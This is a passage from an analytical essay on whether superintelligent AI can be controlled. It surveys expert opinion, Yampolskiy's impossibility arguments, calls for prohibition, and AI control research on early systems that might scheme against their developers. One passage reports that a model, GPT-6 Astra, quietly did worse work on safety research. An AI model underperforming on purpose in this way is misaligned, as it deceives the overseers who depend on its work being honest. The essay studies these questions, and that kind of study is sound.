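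Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of the experts, 63 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its overseers, 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also had participants read short texts about AI, some of them warnings, and their opinions hardly changed. One short text is a weak test, but the result gives little reason to think that more information would persuade the sceptics.

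Only about one in ten of the people Field invited took part, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. The survey also came before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

*Why They Disagree* (December 2025, revised September 2026) used language models to compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and to identify root disagreements, which do not depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers. On whether AI threatens human existence, 40 per cent of the root disagreements were about what causes what, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about present facts and 11 per cent about values.

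Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the dangers are overstated, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capability will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. He also expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and modifying themselves, and thinks people would have no second chance after an existential failure.

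Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and people do not always state their real reasons. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments that the models extracted, but that result does not measure how well the models classified the disagreements.

If the classification is roughly right, more research could narrow the dispute, because experiments can test claims about causes and forecasts can be checked against what happens. Neither method can settle a conflict of values, and *Why They Disagree* warns that the dispute could still harden into one about identity and values. Some of the causal questions are also hard to test safely.

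### The demand for proof first

Yampolskiy thinks that researchers should have started by establishing whether AI can be controlled. According to *On Controllability of AI*, computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, but nobody has done this for control. He places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that control is possible. Ideally, they would provide a constructive proof, which would show both that control is possible and how to achieve it.

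Demanding proof that people can control a superintelligence before spending resources on the problem is close to circular. A constructive proof would include a method of control, and researchers can hardly find a method without spending resources on the search. Scientists often learn whether a problem has a solution only by working on it.

Yampolskiy's paper quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that calling something impossible is a claim about every method anyone will ever think of. A single success refutes such a claim, as the first aeroplane refuted the claim that heavier-than-air flight was impossible. Yudkowsky also says that "impossible" can mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated assumptions or that "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy aims for a proof, but the undecidability theorem rules out only a perfect check that works for every program. His claim that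 no superintelligence could ever be controlled is therefore closer to the second meaning.

Engineers also do useful work on problems that have no general solution. No program can correctly sort all software into viruses and harmless programs, but antivirus software still stops many attacks. Other tools prove that particular programs will halt, and return "unknown" when they can't.

Yampolskiy answers that those engineers can recover from their failures. If antivirus software misses a virus, somebody eventually notices and the maker sends out an update. If the answer is "unknown", a programmer may lose an afternoon. Yampolskiy and Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, argue in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023) that merely probabilistic confidence is unacceptable when the stakes are so high. On the podcast *The Great Simplification*, Yampolskiy compared lasting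 control to a perpetual motion machine. It would have to be a "perpetual safety machine" that never made a mistake, however capable the AI became and whoever tried to hack it.

If safety methods work only some of the time, that is a strong argument against relying on them to build a superintelligence, but a much weaker argument against studying them. A safety tool that returns "unknown" is useful if developers treat that result as a reason not to proceed. Society can reasonably demand much stronger evidence from a company that wants to build a dangerous machine than from a scientist who wants to investigate whether anyone could build it safely.

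Hunt and Yampolskiy come close to accepting this distinction. They want companies to prove that their products are safe, but they also say they would support OpenAI if it stopped developing more powerful models and put all its computing power into aligning AIs with limited capabilities. They object mainly to safety research that continues alongside a race to build superintelligence. In the model's terms, they think false confidence does great harm.

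In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, published in Daily Philosophy, Yampolskiy says humanity's best chance of protecting itself is a balance between human control and AI autonomy. If he is right, someone has to find that balance, and doing so would be research on control.

### Studying the limits of control

Another response to the lack of proof is to try to prove the opposite. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* describes a project, led by Remmelt Ellen, to construct and check a theorem that no one can adequately control artificial general intelligence. The description concedes that nobody has yet written such a theorem in mathematical notation. It argues that if AI cannot be made safe, researchers need to know, because they should then work on restricting its development instead of trying to make it safe.

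The model shows when research into whether control is feasible would be worth doing. Suppose control has a 50 per cent chance of being feasible, and each unit of control research adds 4 points if it is but subtracts 1 through false confidence if it isn't. A unit is then worth 1.5 points on average, so ten units are worth 15. Now suppose one unit could settle whether control is feasible. If it is, the other nine units go to control research and add 36 points. If it isn't, they go to restraint and add 9. The average is 22.5 points, much better than 15.

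The advantage of settling the question first disappears if people are already nearly sure of the answer. If feasibility is 95 per cent likely, spending all ten units on control research is worth 37.5 points, and spending one unit to settle the question first reduces the total to about 34.7. Ellen's case therefore depends on real uncertainty, which the surveys suggest exists among experts.

No single project is likely to settle the question. A proof that control is impossible would apply only to systems that met its assumptions, as the dispute over the halting problem shows, and failing to find such a proof would not establish that control is possible.

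Even so, knowing the limits of what is possible can help people work within them. The impossibility of perpetual motion did not make research on engines pointless. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out that an engine's operating temperatures limit how much of its heat it can turn into work. For an engine running between 500 and 300 kelvin, the limit is 40 per cent. An engineer can therefore tell that an engine achieving 15 per cent has room for improvement and that a promise of 50 per cent is mistaken. Developers might learn from an equivalent result for AI how much capability a given overseer could control.

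The organisers of the Limits to Control Workshop, held at the University of Louisville in June 2025, invited Yampolskiy and other researchers who study limits on control. They hoped, in part, that finding these limits would help identify promising directions for control research.

### Calls for prohibition

Others want governments to act before anyone settles the question. *Superintelligent AI*, a campaign page from the lobbying group ControlAI, states that no method exists to contain or control a superintelligence and calls on countries to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating one. The group counts more than 125 British lawmakers among its supporters. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

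No method exists today for keeping advanced AI under human control, though one may still be found. A prohibition on advanced AI doesn't require proof that control is impossible. Likewise, a city can close a doubtful bridge until engineers show that it will hold, without first proving that it would collapse.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, uses this kind of reasoning. As Hardin reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. The institute counted almost 65,000 signatures by the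 end of October.

The statement gives researchers more reason to work on control, because scientists cannot reach a consensus that superintelligence is controllable unless somebody studies how to control it. Yoshua Bengio, another signatory, said that scientists must work out how to design AI systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people. Supporters can therefore consistently want both a prohibition and a large programme of control research.

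Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that a pause was not enough and that the ban should be permanent, with people getting the benefits of AI from narrow systems that each do one kind of task. Research on controlling superintelligence could still be useful under a permanent ban, because the ban might fail and people would then want to know as much about control as they could. If a ban had a 10 per cent chance of failing in each decade, it would have about a 41 per cent chance of failing within 50 years. But research on control might also tempt governments to lift the ban too early.

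Restraint has technical problems of its own because it depends on more than one country. Yampolskiy said in an interview that not building something was easy, which is true for one person, but he acknowledged that the United States and China would have to press every leading laboratory to stop. Each country would then need, for example, a way to check that the other was complying.

Legislators have begun to consider banning superintelligent AI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) covers an American bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. Developers would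 then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. The bill has little chance of passing the current Congress.

Under the bill, an AI counts as a superintelligence if it exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Officials could not apply the second test without a way to measure that capability. They would also need a way to judge whether the systems they approved were safe. So even a law meant to restrain AI would depend on research into what AI systems can do and how well people can control them.

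### Early systems and later ones

Some researchers try to make early, roughly human-level AI systems safe to use even if those systems deliberately work against their developers. Critics who expect superintelligence to be extremely dangerous argue that most of the risk comes from later, much more capable AI, which these methods are not designed to handle.

People who do this research hope that early AI, once it is safe to use, will help align later systems. The critics think this is more likely to fail because the early AI gives a bad answer than because it is scheming, and preventing sabotage would not prevent that kind of failure. The AI might propose a solution that looks convincing but contains a mistake the developers miss. They could not test it on a superintelligence without risking disaster, so they might build one believing they had solved the problem.

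Evidence from 2026 gives the critics some support. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested showed poor research judgement, apparently without intending to deceive. Expert reviewers caught the faults, but they might not in a field where nobody knows what a right answer looks like. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on safety research supports the other side, because it suggests that some bad answers may not be honest mistakes.

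The objection's importance depends on the size of each risk and how far effort can reduce it. Suppose early systems have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and, if they don't, later systems have a 50 per cent chance. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent. Halving the early risk raises it to 47.5 per cent, while halving the later risk raises it to 67.5 per cent.

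But the later risk is probably harder to reduce. If the effort that halved the early risk cut the later one only from 50 to 48 per cent, the overall chance would rise to just 46.8 per cent, and work on early systems would be the better choice. Defenders of that work add that it was never meant to be a complete plan, and that people have to get through the early stage before they can solve the problems of the later one.

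The objection is most useful for showing what developers still lack. If they intend to rely on AI for safety research, they need ways to catch errors, deliberate or not, in conclusions that nobody can test directly. In an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview recorded in June 2026 and summarised by Tom Reed, the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving said that companies' alignment plans might work, but that he saw no compelling evidence they would survive the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence.

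### Work that is useful on every view

Some research is valuable whether or not control proves feasible. In the model, a unit of work that added 2 points in either case would always be better than restraint, and would be better than control research unless the probability that control is feasible was above 50 per cent.

Measuring how oversight weakens as the capability gap between AI and its overseers grows is a good candidate for research that is useful whether or not control is possible. Someone who expects control to succeed can use the results to choose between methods, someone who thinks it works only up to a limit can use them to estimate where to stop, and someone who thinks it will fail can use them to persuade governments of that. Better ways to check safety research done by AI would also help all three, because each of them needs to know when a proposed solution is wrong.

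Tools that let outsiders see what a developer is training and how its models behave could help enforce a permanent ban, a capability limit or an ordinary safety rule. Security against theft could also help, because a careful developer's safeguards or a government's ban won't achieve much if somebody can copy the model and run it elsewhere. Resilience is also useful on most views about whether AI can be controlled.

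Researchers could also make limited AI systems safer and more useful. *On Controllability of AI* accepts that narrow systems can be made safe, because they have a finite range of choices and designers can, at least in theory, guard against every bad one. Progress on these systems would help people who want AI to remain a tool, and would make it easier to decide against building a superintelligence. If narrow systems could deliver 80 per cent of the medical benefits people hoped to get from a superintelligence, governments would give up much less by refusing to build one.

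Even safety testing can create false confidence. If a company publishes only the tests that its models pass, the public learns very little about how safe the models are. Researchers can reduce this danger by stating in advance which results would count as failure, and by publishing those results when they occur.

Irving expects that full superintelligence could arrive within two or three years. If it does, a ten-year programme to measure the limits of oversight would finish too late to affect the decision to build it. Researchers who take that possibility seriously have reason to start with work that could change what companies and governments do within a year or two.
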